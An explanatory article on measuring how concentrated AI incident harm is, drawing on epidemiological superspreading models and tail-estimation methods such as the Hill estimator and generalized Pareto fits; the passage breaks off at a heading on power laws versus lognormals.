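# Heavy-tailed harm distributions and AI incident monitoring

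## What does it mean for harm to be heavy-tailed?

A harm distribution describes how often harms of different sizes occur. It is heavy-tailed if very large harms are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential curve, so that a few events can account for much of the total harm. Researchers have reported heavy tails in the sizes of earthquakes, stock returns and the number of households that lose power in a blackout. AI incident monitoring collects and analyses records of harm from AI systems. The extent to which that harm is concentrated in a few events affects nearly everything a monitor does, from sampling to raising alarms.

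Epidemiologists dealt with a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. An infected person passed the virus to two or three others on average, but hardly anyone was close to that average. In *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, Endo and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of infectious people accounted for 80% of transmission. Expecting the same of AI harm mixes two statistical ideas that need separate evidence, and both depend on what counts as a case.

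### Incidents, severity and exposure

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that qualify: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, or caused far less than it could have.

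Sources differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Perset and Aranda class near misses as "hazards" rather than incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes "near harm" events among its incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Two databases can therefore list different numbers of incidents even when they record the same facts.

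Severity is the size of the harm in one incident, in stated units such as people harmed, deaths or money lost. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, conversations or users. The three quantities fit together in a simple product:

total harm = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × mean severity

If the rate of incidents per conversation halves while the number of conversations triples and the average incident becomes twice as bad, total harm triples even though the incident rate has improved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds signs of a similar pattern, in which incidents per unit of usage fall while the largest losses per incident rise. Its examples are an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 and a 2025 lawsuit over fabricated claims in Google's AI search results, which reportedly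 cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Two anecdotes are weak evidence that the largest losses are growing, and the paper concludes only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody works to control the largest risks.

Insurers and risk analysts usually model how often losses occur separately from how large they are. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) used one distribution for the number of extreme losses and another for their size, drawing on a database of more than 200,000 cybercrime complaints to the French gendarmerie. The separation matters because a safety measure can change one without changing the other. For example, better training may prevent many of a model's small errors without reducing the worst harm it could do with access to a bank account.

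### Many cases from one source, or one enormous case

A company might run a thousand chatbots, each for a different shop, and count the wrong refunds that each one grants in a year. If all the chatbots err independently at the same constant rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. But if most of them never err and a few err hundreds of times, the variance is far above the mean, and statisticians call the counts overdispersed. Epidemiologists measure this clustering with the dispersion parameter k of the negative binomial distribution, their usual model of superspreading. A smaller k means that a few sources account for a larger share of the total.

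The term "heavy-tailed" describes how the sizes of single events are distributed. Nair, Wierman and Zwart give the standard definition in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*: a distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of any exponential distribution. They also warn that people use "heavy-tailed", "fat-tailed", "power-law" and "scale-free" interchangeably, and that the same word can mean different things in different fields. A power law is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding size x falls as x to the power minus α. A smaller α, called the tail index, means a heavier tail.

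In an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor each time the size increases by a fixed amount, whereas in a power law it falls by the same factor each time the size doubles. Suppose incidents harm three people on average. If severities are exponential, about one incident in 22,000 harms more than 30 people, and one that harms more than 300 will in practice never happen. If severities follow a power law with the same mean, a minimum of one person and α = 1.5, about one incident in 160 harms more than 30 people and one in 5,200 harms more than 300.

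The negative binomial belongs on the exponential side of this divide. Wong and Collins (2020) point out in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed* that its tail is exponential when k is 1 or less, the range that covers the coronavirus estimates. A small k is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail. For example, with a mean of 3 and k = 0.1, which is very strong clustering, every additional 100 infections from one person makes the outcome more than 25 times rarer far out in the tail. In a power law with α = 1.5, going from 1,000 to 1,100 infections lowers the chance by only about 13%.

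I think the confusion is understandable.

In an epidemic, the number of people one person infects is both a count per source and the size of a superspreading event. Even so, estimating k could not settle how heavy the tail was, so researchers had to study the tail itself. Wong and Collins gathered 60 superspreading events from the literature on two coronaviruses, the largest with 187 infections, and found a tail too heavy for a negative binomial, with α between 1 and 2. A later analysis by Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve found that the tail for COVID-19 may be heavy, but substantially less so than Wong and Collins had found.

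In AI systems, either property can easily occur without the other. If a few of the thousand chatbots grant nearly all the wrong refunds and every refund is worth $50, the counts are overdispersed but the severities have no tail. If instead all thousand err equally often but the cost of an error follows a power law, no chatbot stands out by its error count, yet one error may cost more than all the others combined. The company could deal with the $50 refunds by finding and repairing the bad chatbots. That would do little about the costly errors in the second case, where a cap on what any chatbot can spend would help more.

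### Concentrated in what?

The claim that AI harm is concentrated is incomplete without a unit. Harm could be concentrated in a few events, a few systems or the companies behind them, a few inputs (the particular prompts or road scenes that make a system fail), a few users, or a few victims. It may be concentrated when measured by one of these units but not by another.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between recording such a case as one event and recording the harm to each family as its own incident. The choice can affect whether the recorded harms look heavy-tailed. In an invented case of the same type, 10,000 families each lose about the same amount. A single record of the total loss may be far larger than anything else in a database, while 10,000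 separate records would have no heavy tail. Either way, one system accounts for all of the harm, and the harm is spread evenly over the victims.

Popular chatbots can produce a similar pattern without any scandal. Paeth and colleagues note that when an application has millions of users, even a small probability of a false answer can affect thousands of them. The harm then comes from one system but is spread across many users. The reverse also happens when harassers use a dozen image generators to make fake pictures of one woman, because one person bears all the harm but each system produces only part of it.

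Epidemiology makes a similar distinction between sources and victims. According to *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases*, people who are biologically more infectious than others are not necessarily "super-receivers" who also catch the disease more readily. But when people are superspreaders because they have many contacts, they may well also be more likely to catch it.

How concentrated harm appears also depends on which users the comparison includes. The top 1% of everyone who uses a system is a different group from the top 1% of users who appear in an incident report. Leaving out users with no incidents makes harm look more evenly spread than it is.

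### Lorenz curves, Gini indices and top shares

Economists studying income and wealth developed the standard tools for describing concentration. A Lorenz curve for harm plots the fraction of total harm that comes from each fraction of incidents, counting up from the least severe. If all incidents are equally severe, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal they are, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. It is 0 when all incidents are equally severe and approaches 1 when one incident out of many causes all the harm. The top share is the fraction of total harm that comes from a given top fraction of incidents or sources, such as the most harmful 1%.

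If nine incidents harm one person each and a tenth harms 91, the top 10% of incidents account for 91% of the harm, and the Gini index is 0.81.

A Gini index summarizes the whole curve in one number, so very different distributions can have the same index. It is 0.5 for exponential severities and also for severities that follow a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with α = 1.5. Yet the top 1% of incidents account for about 6% of the harm in the exponential case and 22% in the Pareto case. The top share is therefore more informative for anyone worried about extreme events.

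For a Pareto distribution the top share has a short formula, which Newman derives in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Measure severity in multiples of the smallest incident. The fraction of incidents larger than x is then p = x^(−α), and the fraction of total harm in those incidents is x^(−(α−1)). Eliminating x gives

top share = p^(1 − 1/α)

for any α above 1. (Newman's own exponent is larger by one than the tail index, because he describes the density of the distribution instead of the chance of exceeding a size.) The table applies the formula, together with the Gini index of a Pareto distribution, 1/(2α − 1).

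| Tail index α | Top 1% of incidents hold | Top 10% hold | Top 20% hold | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 34% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | 45% | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 58% | 0.50 |
| 1.16 | 53% | 73% | 80% | 0.76 |
| 1.1 | 66% | 81% | 86% | 0.83 |

The "80/20 rule" corresponds to an α of about 1.16. All five rows of the table are heavy-tailed, so knowing only that harm is heavy-tailed tells us little about how concentrated it is. Near the bottom of the table, small differences in α also change the concentration a great deal, and α is hard to estimate from few data.

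The formula does not apply when α is 1 or below, because the distribution has no finite mean. Any actual set of incidents still has an average, but it never settles, because it jumps with each new record event. Newman's figures for the intensity of wars imply a tail index of about 0.8. Dacorogna and colleagues found that the French cybercrime losses have a finite mean, which they describe as a necessary condition for insurability.

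When the tail is heavy, a top share calculated from a sample, such as a set of incident records, tends to be too low because the sample usually lacks the very largest events that the distribution can produce. Taleb and Douady demonstrate this bias in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) and find that it can remain significant even in very large samples.

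The other problem is units. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the Lorenz curve and the Gini index to harm with several dimensions and applies them to 1,498 AI incidents. The severity ratings in those records are ordinal, so they rank incidents from minor to severe but don't specify how many minor incidents equal a severe one. Measuring concentration in such ratings can help set priorities among types of harm, but calculating the share of deaths or financial losses in the worst 1% of incidents requires records of the deaths and losses themselves.

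### What a typical month leaves out

A monitor who receives 20 incident reports a month will receive 2,400 in ten years. If severities follow a Pareto distribution, the top-share formula with p = 1/2,400 gives the share of long-run harm that comes from incidents so severe that only one is expected every ten years. At α = 3 that share is under 1%, and a few ordinary months give a fair picture of the harm. At α = 1.5 it is about 7%. At α = 1.1 it is about 49%, so roughly half of the harm comes from events that the monitor may not see in a decade.

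The typical incident is also a poor guide to average harm. At α = 1.1, with a minimum of one person harmed, half of all incidents harm fewer than two people, while the mean is 11. With such a distribution, one should expect runs of quiet months most of the time, so they are weak evidence that a system has become safer.

Heavy tails also change the likely explanation for a bad month. With light tails, an unusually high average most likely means that most incidents were somewhat worse than usual, and a monitor should look for a shared cause. With many heavy-tailed distributions, the most likely explanation is one huge value, a pattern probabilists call the "catastrophe principle" (*When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, 2020). The monitor then learns more from investigating that one incident than from studying the month's average. Even a string of bad months may result from one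 event. *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes* (2025) examines processes in which each shock carries over into later periods, and finds that when the tails are heavy, a cluster of extreme values often results from a single extreme shock.

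## How do epidemiologists measure superspreading?

During the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a few patients each infected large numbers of people, while most infected nobody. These superspreaders had no obvious features in common, so doctors could not have identified them beforehand. Most epidemic models of the time described transmission by the reproduction number R, the mean number of people each infected person infects. R was about 1.6 in Singapore's outbreak, but this mean does not show how much the number of infections varied between patients.

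In 2005, James Lloyd-Smith, Sebastian Schreiber, Peter Kopp and Wayne Getz proposed in *Nature* that epidemiologists keep R and add a dispersion parameter, k. Most studies of superspreading still use this approach. *Moving beyond averages* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz, 2006) explains the reasoning at greater length.

### From differences between people to a distribution

Suppose that each infected person has their own value of ν (the Greek letter nu), the number of people they are expected to infect. It depends on factors such as how much virus they shed, how many people they meet while infectious, and how soon a hospital isolates them. The same person might have a high ν in a week of parties and a low one in a week at home. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues modeled the combined effect of these factors by treating ν as a random draw from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for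 positive quantities, with mean R and shape parameter k.

Luck comes on top of these differences. Someone with ν = 4 will not always infect exactly four people, so the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν. Averaging over all possible values of ν gives the negative binomial distribution. Its variance has one part due to luck, R, and another due to differences between people, R²/k:

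variance = R + R²/k = R(1 + R/k)

As k grows without limit, the second part vanishes, everyone has the same ν, and the distribution becomes Poisson. At k = 1 the distribution is geometric, as in conventional models where everyone transmits at the same rate but recovers after an exponentially distributed time. When k is below 1, ν varies more from person to person than it does in those models.

The chance that a case infects nobody is (1 + R/k)^(−k). For SARS in Singapore, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated R = 1.63 and k = 0.16, which gives a chance of about 68%, compared with 20% under a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The difference is far larger in the upper tail, where the chance of infecting ten or more people is about 1 in 21 with k = 0.16 and about 1 in 120,000 under the Poisson.

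The value of k also determines what share of expected transmission comes from the most infectious people, regardless of R. The most infectious 20% account for about 88% of expected transmission when k = 0.16 and about 52% when k = 1.

Those shares refer to ν, which nobody observes. Shares calculated from actual infections are higher because chance also makes some people infect more than others, especially when R is low. If R were 0.32 and everyone were equally infectious, about 73% of cases would infect nobody, and the top 20% would account for 77% of infections by chance alone. A monitor who counted incidents across a thousand equally safe chatbots, with a mean of 0.32 incidents each, would find the same 77%. An "80/20" pattern in rare events is therefore poor evidence that the sources differ. Estimating k is one way to separate real differences from chance.

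### SARS, smallpox and other diseases

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues fitted the model to 12 datasets on eight directly transmitted infections, all from before specific outbreak controls began. The table shows six of these datasets. Its last two columns give the results of the formula above, first using the estimated k and then assuming everyone is equally infectious.

| Outbreak | Cases | R | k (90% interval) | Infect nobody | Infect nobody if all are alike |
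|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | 57 | 1.63 | 0.16 (0.11–0.64) | 68% | 20% |
| Measles, US, 1997–1999 | 165 | 0.63 | 0.23 (0.16–0.39) | 74% | 53% |
| Smallpox (major), Europe, 1958–1973 | 32 | 3.19 | 0.37 (0.26–0.69) | 43% | 4% |
| Monkeypox, Zaire, 1980–1984 | 147 | 0.32 | 0.58 (0.32–3.57) | 78% | 73% |
| Smallpox (minor), England, 1966 | 25 | 1.60 | 0.65 (0.34–2.32) | 45% | 20% |
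| Pneumonic plague, six outbreaks | 74 | 1.32 | 1.37 (0.88–3.53) | 40% | 27% |

The Poisson distribution fitted badly in almost every case. The evidence that k is below 1 varies by disease. It is strong for SARS, measles and the major form of smallpox, but for minor smallpox, monkeypox and plague, the simpler geometric distribution did slightly better once the comparison penalized the negative binomial for its extra parameter. The data came from published reports, which may over-represent unusual outbreaks.

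At least four definitions of a superspreading event were used for SARS alone, each with its own arbitrary cutoff. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues replaced them with a rule that works for any disease. They count a case as a superspreading event if it infects more people than the 99th percentile of a Poisson distribution with mean R, which describes how infections per case would vary by chance if everyone were equally infectious. For R = 1.63, the 99th percentile is 5, so a case must infect at least six people to qualify.

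In Singapore, 3 of 57 cases qualified as superspreading events. The fitted negative binomial predicts about five, and the Poisson fewer than one. The observed proportion lay within the negative binomial's 95% range in all eight datasets, but outside the Poisson's range in five. Because the largest dataset had only 147 cases, the comparison tests how often moderately large events happen but provides little evidence about the most extreme ones, for which Wong and Collins found a heavier tail.

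### Why most outbreaks die out and a few explode

An outbreak that starts with one case dies out if everyone whom that case infects starts a chain that dies out as well. If q is the probability of dying out, this reasoning gives an equation for it:

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

When R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1, so every outbreak ends by itself. When R is above 1, there is also a solution below 1, which depends heavily on k. With Singapore's values, q is about 88%, whereas it would be 34% with the same R and no differences between people.

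Clustering therefore makes a new disease more likely to die out, but the outbreaks that survive grow faster. Averaged over all introductions, including those that die out, cases still multiply by R each generation, whatever k is. If only 12% of outbreaks survive instead of 66%, the survivors must eventually be about five and a half times as large on average to produce the same mean. An outbreak usually survives because a superspreader appeared early. In 2003, many places received SARS cases without sustained transmission, while a few cities had dramatic outbreaks. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to this mechanism.

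Superspreading also makes a lack of past major outbreaks less reassuring. If an animal virus with R near 3 jumped to humans, a model that assumes everyone is equally infectious would predict a major outbreak after about 95% of jumps. With k = 0.16, the figure is about 25%, so the virus could jump to humans several times before it caused an outbreak large enough to notice.

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues recalculated the extinction probabilities directly from the observed counts to check that these results did not depend on the shape of the negative binomial distribution. The two sets agreed closely. The calculation still assumes that the supply of people to infect never runs low and that cases are independent, so that a superspreader's contacts are no more likely than anyone else to become superspreaders.

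### Slowing everyone or stopping a few

Health authorities can halve R by making everyone half as infectious, for example with masks, or by completely isolating a random half of all infected people. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues proved that isolation is always more likely to end the outbreak if R is still above 1 after the reduction.

With R = 3 and k = 0.16, one introduced case has about a 10% chance of starting a major outbreak if everyone becomes half as infectious, and about a 5% chance if authorities isolate a random half of people. Without individual differences in infectiousness, the chances would be 58% and 29%. The risk under isolation is half as high in both settings because authorities may isolate the first case, so the advantage doesn't depend on clustering. If they miss the first case, isolating half of the people each person infects has the same effect on the chance of a major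 outbreak as preventing half of each person's infections. However, outbreaks that survive isolation grow more explosively.

Clustering matters much more when authorities can tell who is likely to spread the disease. Suppose they can isolate 20% of cases in an outbreak like Singapore's, where R = 1.63 and k = 0.16. If they choose at random, R falls to 1.30. If half of the people they isolate come from the most infectious fifth, R falls to about 0.89 and the outbreak is certain to end. If all of them do, R falls to 0.19. With less clustering (k = 1), isolating half from the most infectious fifth would leave R at about 1.11.

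These gains depend on recognizing likely spreaders in advance, which nobody could do with SARS. Risky situations may be easier to recognize than risky people. *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Quilty, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) combined British surveys of daily contacts with measurements of viral load over the course of an infection. In its simulations, k was between 1.5 and 1.9 when only viral load varied between people, and between 0.11 and 0.74 when only contacts varied, nearly as low as when both varied. Most infected people were highly infectious on at least one day, but few of them had a large number of contacts on that day.

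This suggests focusing control measures on gatherings. Quilty and colleagues found that, with contacts at pre-pandemic levels, testing people only before events where they would meet more than ten others would reduce transmission about as much as testing everyone every three days. Both strategies needed very high uptake to bring R below 1.

### Estimating k from data

The simplest estimate of k requires only R and the share of cases who infected nobody. Epidemiologists set that share equal to (1 + R/k)^(−k) and solve for k. Surveillance reports often contain little beyond these two figures.

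Contact tracing can supply a full list of how many people each case infected. Epidemiologists then usually estimate k by maximum likelihood. Under the negative binomial, the probability that a case infects x people is

P(x) = Γ(k + x) / (x! Γ(k)) × (k/(R + k))^k × (R/(R + k))^x

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For any candidate values of R and k, multiplying these probabilities over all the cases gives the likelihood of the whole list. The best estimates are the values that make it largest. For R that is simply the mean of the list, but k has no such formula, so a computer has to search for it.

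Counting the cases in each transmission chain is much easier than tracing who infected whom. When R is below 1, every chain ends on its own, and epidemiologists can use the chain sizes to estimate k. A chain of one means the first case infected nobody, and a chain of two means the first case infected one person, who infected nobody. Longer chains can arise in several ways, so the likelihood of each size is the sum of their probabilities. For a given R, stronger clustering produces more isolated cases and more large chains, but fewer medium-sized ones.

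Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R (0) and Transmission Heterogeneity*, tried both methods on the unusually detailed monkeypox records from Zaire. Both gave the same estimate of R, with the same confidence interval, because the number of infections between people is the number of cases minus the number of chains, whoever infected whom. The two estimates of k were also similar, at around a third, but the estimate from chain sizes had a wider confidence interval. Both were lower than the 0.58 in the table, which used only the infections caused by the first case in each chain. Later cases may have varied more than first cases in how many people they infected.

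Some newer methods need even less contact tracing. *Estimating Re and overdispersion in secondary cases* (2025) infers k from the sizes of clusters of identical viral genomes. *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* (2025) uses only counts of new cases over time. It gives k = 0.32 and 0.41 for two COVID-19 outbreaks in New Zealand, close to an earlier estimate of 0.29 from contact tracing there.

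### Small samples and missing cases

Small samples often lack the largest values, so they tend to make estimates of k too high, just as they make estimates of top shares too low. Lloyd-Smith (2007) measured this bias in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter* by simulating 10,000 datasets for each combination of three means, six values of k and four sample sizes, and then trying to recover the k he had used.

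When k was 1 or less, estimates from ten cases were unreliable, especially if the mean was 1 or lower. With 30 cases, the median estimate was nearly right, but many individual estimates were far too high. Estimates from 100 or more cases were accurate. Nominal 90% confidence intervals usually contained the true k less than 90% of the time, and most of the intervals that missed it were too high, which made transmission look more even than it was.

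Lloyd-Smith then removed data to imitate the kinds of gaps that real surveillance can leave. If every infection has the same chance of going unrecorded, the estimated mean falls but the estimate of k becomes only slightly less accurate, much as it would for a disease with a lower R. Missing the people who infected nobody does more damage to the estimate, and this happens easily because no cluster of cases draws attention to them.

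With Singapore's values, about 680 of 1,000 cases would infect nobody. If surveillance missed half of those, the remaining 660 cases would have a mean of 2.5 infections each, and about 51% of them would have infected nobody. This error would raise the estimate of k from 0.16 to 0.30. Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct the error. In the simulations, larger samples often made the problem worse because the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

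Lloyd-Smith had also worried that large outbreaks would exaggerate clustering, since they tend to have early superspreaders. They did not make estimates of k too low, but they did distort estimates of R, badly when the true R was below 1. An outbreak that reaches 30 cases must include at least 29 infections, so its estimated R is at least 29/30 even if the true value is 0.5.

He concluded that there was little risk of overestimating clustering from any of these causes. But he generated all his data from a negative binomial distribution, so the simulations could not show what happens when data don't follow that distribution. He also noted that pooling groups with different transmission patterns usually gives a k below the average of the groups' k values.

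Estimates of k also depend on how researchers treat the last people in a traced chain. These people have no recorded onward infections, either because they infected nobody or because the tracing stopped. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* (2022) estimates k with and without them. Leaving them out makes the estimates about ten times higher. The median for SARS becomes 0.87, and MERS, Ebola and influenza no longer look overdispersed.

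### Why estimates for COVID-19 disagree

*Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall, 2023) reviewed 42 estimates of k from 28 studies. The estimates ranged from 0.04 to 2.97, with a median of 0.31, and 26 of the studies reported values below 1. A meta-analysis of 32 estimates gave a pooled value of 0.41 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.60). An earlier review, *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19* (2021), found estimates between 0.12 and 0.20 for SARS and between 0.06 and 2.94 for MERS.

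There is therefore good evidence that COVID-19 transmission is strongly clustered, but not for any particular value of k. In the meta-analysis, I², the share of variation between estimates beyond sampling error, was 100%. The differences in k matter because they change the expected share of cases that infect nobody. If R is 2.5, that share is about 45% at k = 0.41 and 72% at k = 0.1.

Estimates of k vary partly because of which cases researchers include. In the Indian state of Karnataka, Gupta and colleagues estimated k at 0.04 from all 6,824 cases, 0.12 from the 956 whose contacts officials had definitely traced, and 0.22 from the three largest clusters. In the data, a case whose contacts were not traced looks the same as one that infected nobody, which probably explains much of the difference between the first two figures.

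Contact tracing can also overestimate k, making transmission look more even than it is, if tracers miss superspreading events. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* suggests this as a reason why tracing in Shenzhen gave k = 0.58 while outbreak sizes in different countries gave about 0.1.

Estimates of k also depend on the setting. In the Chinese province of Hunan, Sun and colleagues estimated k = 0.72 for infections within households and 0.14 for infections in the wider community. A household limits how many people anyone can infect. A national estimate combines these settings in proportions that change when schools close or people stop meeting. After restrictions began, k rose from 0.14 to 0.77 in the city of Tianjin, although the later estimate was very uncertain, but it fell from 0.70 to 0.41 among New Zealanders aged 10 to 65.

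Some researchers estimate k repeatedly during an epidemic. *Time-varying overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (2023) does this for Japan, using the cases from one week on either side of each date. Some windows contained too few cases for a stable estimate and were excluded.

Even a precise estimate of k can be misleading as a measure of danger. In simulations by Quilty and colleagues, regular rapid testing reduced the proportion of people who infected more than ten others, yet k sometimes fell, which on its own would suggest that superspreading had become worse. It fell because testing also greatly increased the number of people who infected nobody, and this affected k more than the reduction in large events did.

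## How can one tell how heavy a tail is?

Wong and Collins found a heavy tail in coronavirus superspreading, with α between 1 and 2, using 45 events from COVID-19 and 15 from SARS. In each event, one person infected more than six others, and the mean was 19.7 infections. They pooled the two diseases because the sample was small, with only 60 events in total.

To test the result, they multiplied every event by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and separately deleted up to ten events at random, repeating each test 10,000 times. The estimate of α always stayed below 2. These tests cover random errors and missing events but cannot detect a problem with the pooling.

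Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023) raised that objection in *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions*. The two largest of the 60 events were SARS, and a statistical test suggested that SARS and COVID-19 had different distributions (p = 0.015). For the 45 COVID-19 events alone, α was about 4. It was also about 4 in contact-tracing records of 88,527 infected people from two Indian states, none of whom had infected more than 39 others.

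Wong and Collins's central estimate of α, about 1.7, makes an event ten times as large about 50 times rarer, whereas an α of 4 makes it 10,000 times rarer. The reply is convincing for COVID-19, because the Indian records cover everyone traced, whereas spectacular events are overrepresented in published reports. SARS may well have had the heavier tail, but 15 events are too few to be sure.

### Infinite variances and infinite means

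A power law has infinite variance when α is 2 or below, and it also has no finite mean when α is 1 or below. The variance of actual records can still be calculated when α is 2 or below, but it never settles on a value as more records are added. The same is true of their average when α is 1 or below.

Distributions with no finite mean are easy to produce. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the example of dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1. The result has α = 1, so its mean is infinite.

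Even a finite mean can be out of reach in practice. Suppose severities follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum of one person harmed, so that the true mean is 11. In 1,000 records, the typical largest event is the size that one incident in 1,000 exceeds:

1,000^(1/1.1) ≈ 534

By the top-share formula, incidents larger than this account for 0.001^(1 − 1/1.1), or about 53%, of expected harm. But a sample of 1,000 records contains only one such incident on average, and 37% of samples contain none. The sample mean is typically about 6. It is below 11 in roughly nine samples out of ten, and in the rest one enormous event pushes it above 11, sometimes far above.

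Collecting more records improves the estimate of the mean very slowly. When the variance is finite, four times as many records halve the typical error. At α = 1.1, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many, and even a million records typically give a mean of only about 8. The usual confidence intervals for a mean assume a finite variance, so they are unreliable here.

### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

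The simplest way to look at a tail is a survival plot, which shows the fraction of incidents larger than each size, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α, while an exponential distribution gives a downward curve that keeps getting steeper. Wong and Collins began with this kind of plot.

But a line that looks straight is weak evidence. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve). All three plots looked roughly straight. The differences should show at the right-hand end, but only a few values fall there.

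Fitting a line by ordinary regression adds another problem. Clauset and colleagues simulated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 1.5 and fitted lines to histograms of them. These fits gave an α of 0.5 or less, which would imply an infinite mean when the true one was finite. The standard errors were small and gave no hint of the mistake. Lines fitted to survival plots did better, with values between about 1.4 and 1.6. (The exponents in their paper, like Newman's, are larger by one.)

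### The Hill estimator

A better method uses the logarithms of the sizes. If severities above some threshold u follow a power law, then the logarithm of severity divided by u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Averaging those logarithms and inverting the result gives the Hill estimator:

α ≈ m / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_m/u)]

where x₁ to x_m are the severities of the m incidents above the threshold.

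Suppose five incidents harmed more than 10 people each, and the numbers harmed were 12, 15, 20, 40 and 200. The natural logarithms of their ratios to 10 average 1.13, so the estimate of α is 1/1.13, or 0.88. Its standard error is about α/√m, or 0.39, so the true value could easily be 0.4 or 1.5.

With 100 incidents above the threshold and an estimated α of 1.1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.9 to 1.3, so a monitor still could not tell whether the mean was finite. Ruling out an α of 1 would take more than 450 incidents above the threshold.

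The Hill estimator also assumes a heavy tail. It returns a positive α for any data, including data from an exponential distribution. Counts of people pose a further problem because they contain many ties. In the Indian records, Daouia and colleagues found that the Hill estimate varied so much with the threshold that they could not choose a value. They relied instead on a whole-number version of the next method.

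### Excesses over a threshold

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that models the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them. One of its main theorems concerns excesses, the amounts by which events exceed a threshold. For a very wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

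Here β sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) determines what kind of tail the distribution has.

| Shape ξ | Kind of tail | Tail index α | Variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Stops at a maximum | None | Finite | Finite |
| 0 | Exponential | None | Finite | Finite |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Power law | Above 2 | Finite | Finite |
| From 0.5 to just below 1 | Power law | Above 1, up to 2 | Infinite | Finite |
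| 1 or more | Power law | 1 or below | Infinite | Infinite |

For positive ξ, the tail index is simply 1/ξ. When ξ is negative, no event can exceed the threshold by more than β/|ξ|.

Unlike the Hill estimator, this method can provide evidence against a heavy tail, because ξ can be zero or negative. Wong and Collins cited records of 5,165 South Korean cases from early 2020 as further support for a heavy tail. When Daouia and colleagues fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the same records, the 90% interval for ξ included zero, so an exponential tail remained possible. In a larger Korean dataset from the summer of 2021, the interval excluded zero and the estimated α was nearly 5.

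Daouia and colleagues got a different result when they studied clusters, counting everyone infected in a local outbreak instead of only those infected by one person. They judged the tail heavy in 13 of 15 countries and US states. In Colorado, which had the most clusters, α was about 1.9. So how heavy the tail is depends on what counts as an event, even for one virus.

A mean excess plot is a quick visual check that shows, for each threshold, how far the events above it exceed it on average. If severities are exponential with a mean of 3, incidents that harm more than 100 people exceed 100 by only 3 on average. If they follow a power law with α = 1.5, the average excess is 200. A rising line therefore suggests a heavy tail, although the right-hand end of the line is erratic because few events exceed the highest thresholds. Chen and Wang warn that the check does not work when the mean is infinite.

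### Where does the tail begin?

The Hill estimator and the generalized Pareto distribution both require a threshold. If it is too low, ordinary incidents that do not follow the tail's pattern distort the estimate, and if it is too high, hardly any data are left.

Analysts commonly plot the estimate against the threshold and look for a flat stretch. In Chen and Wang's example of wildfire-fighting costs in Alberta, Canada, the estimate settles at about 0.85 once only the top 5% of fires remain. Some datasets have no flat stretch, and when there is one, two analysts may choose different points on it.

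Clauset and colleagues proposed a more objective rule. Their method fits a power law above each possible threshold and measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fit, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. It keeps the threshold with the smallest distance. In a deliberately difficult simulation, the method needed about 1,000 events in the tail to work well. The simulations also showed that setting the threshold somewhat too high harms the fit much less than setting it too low.

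### Power law or lognormal?

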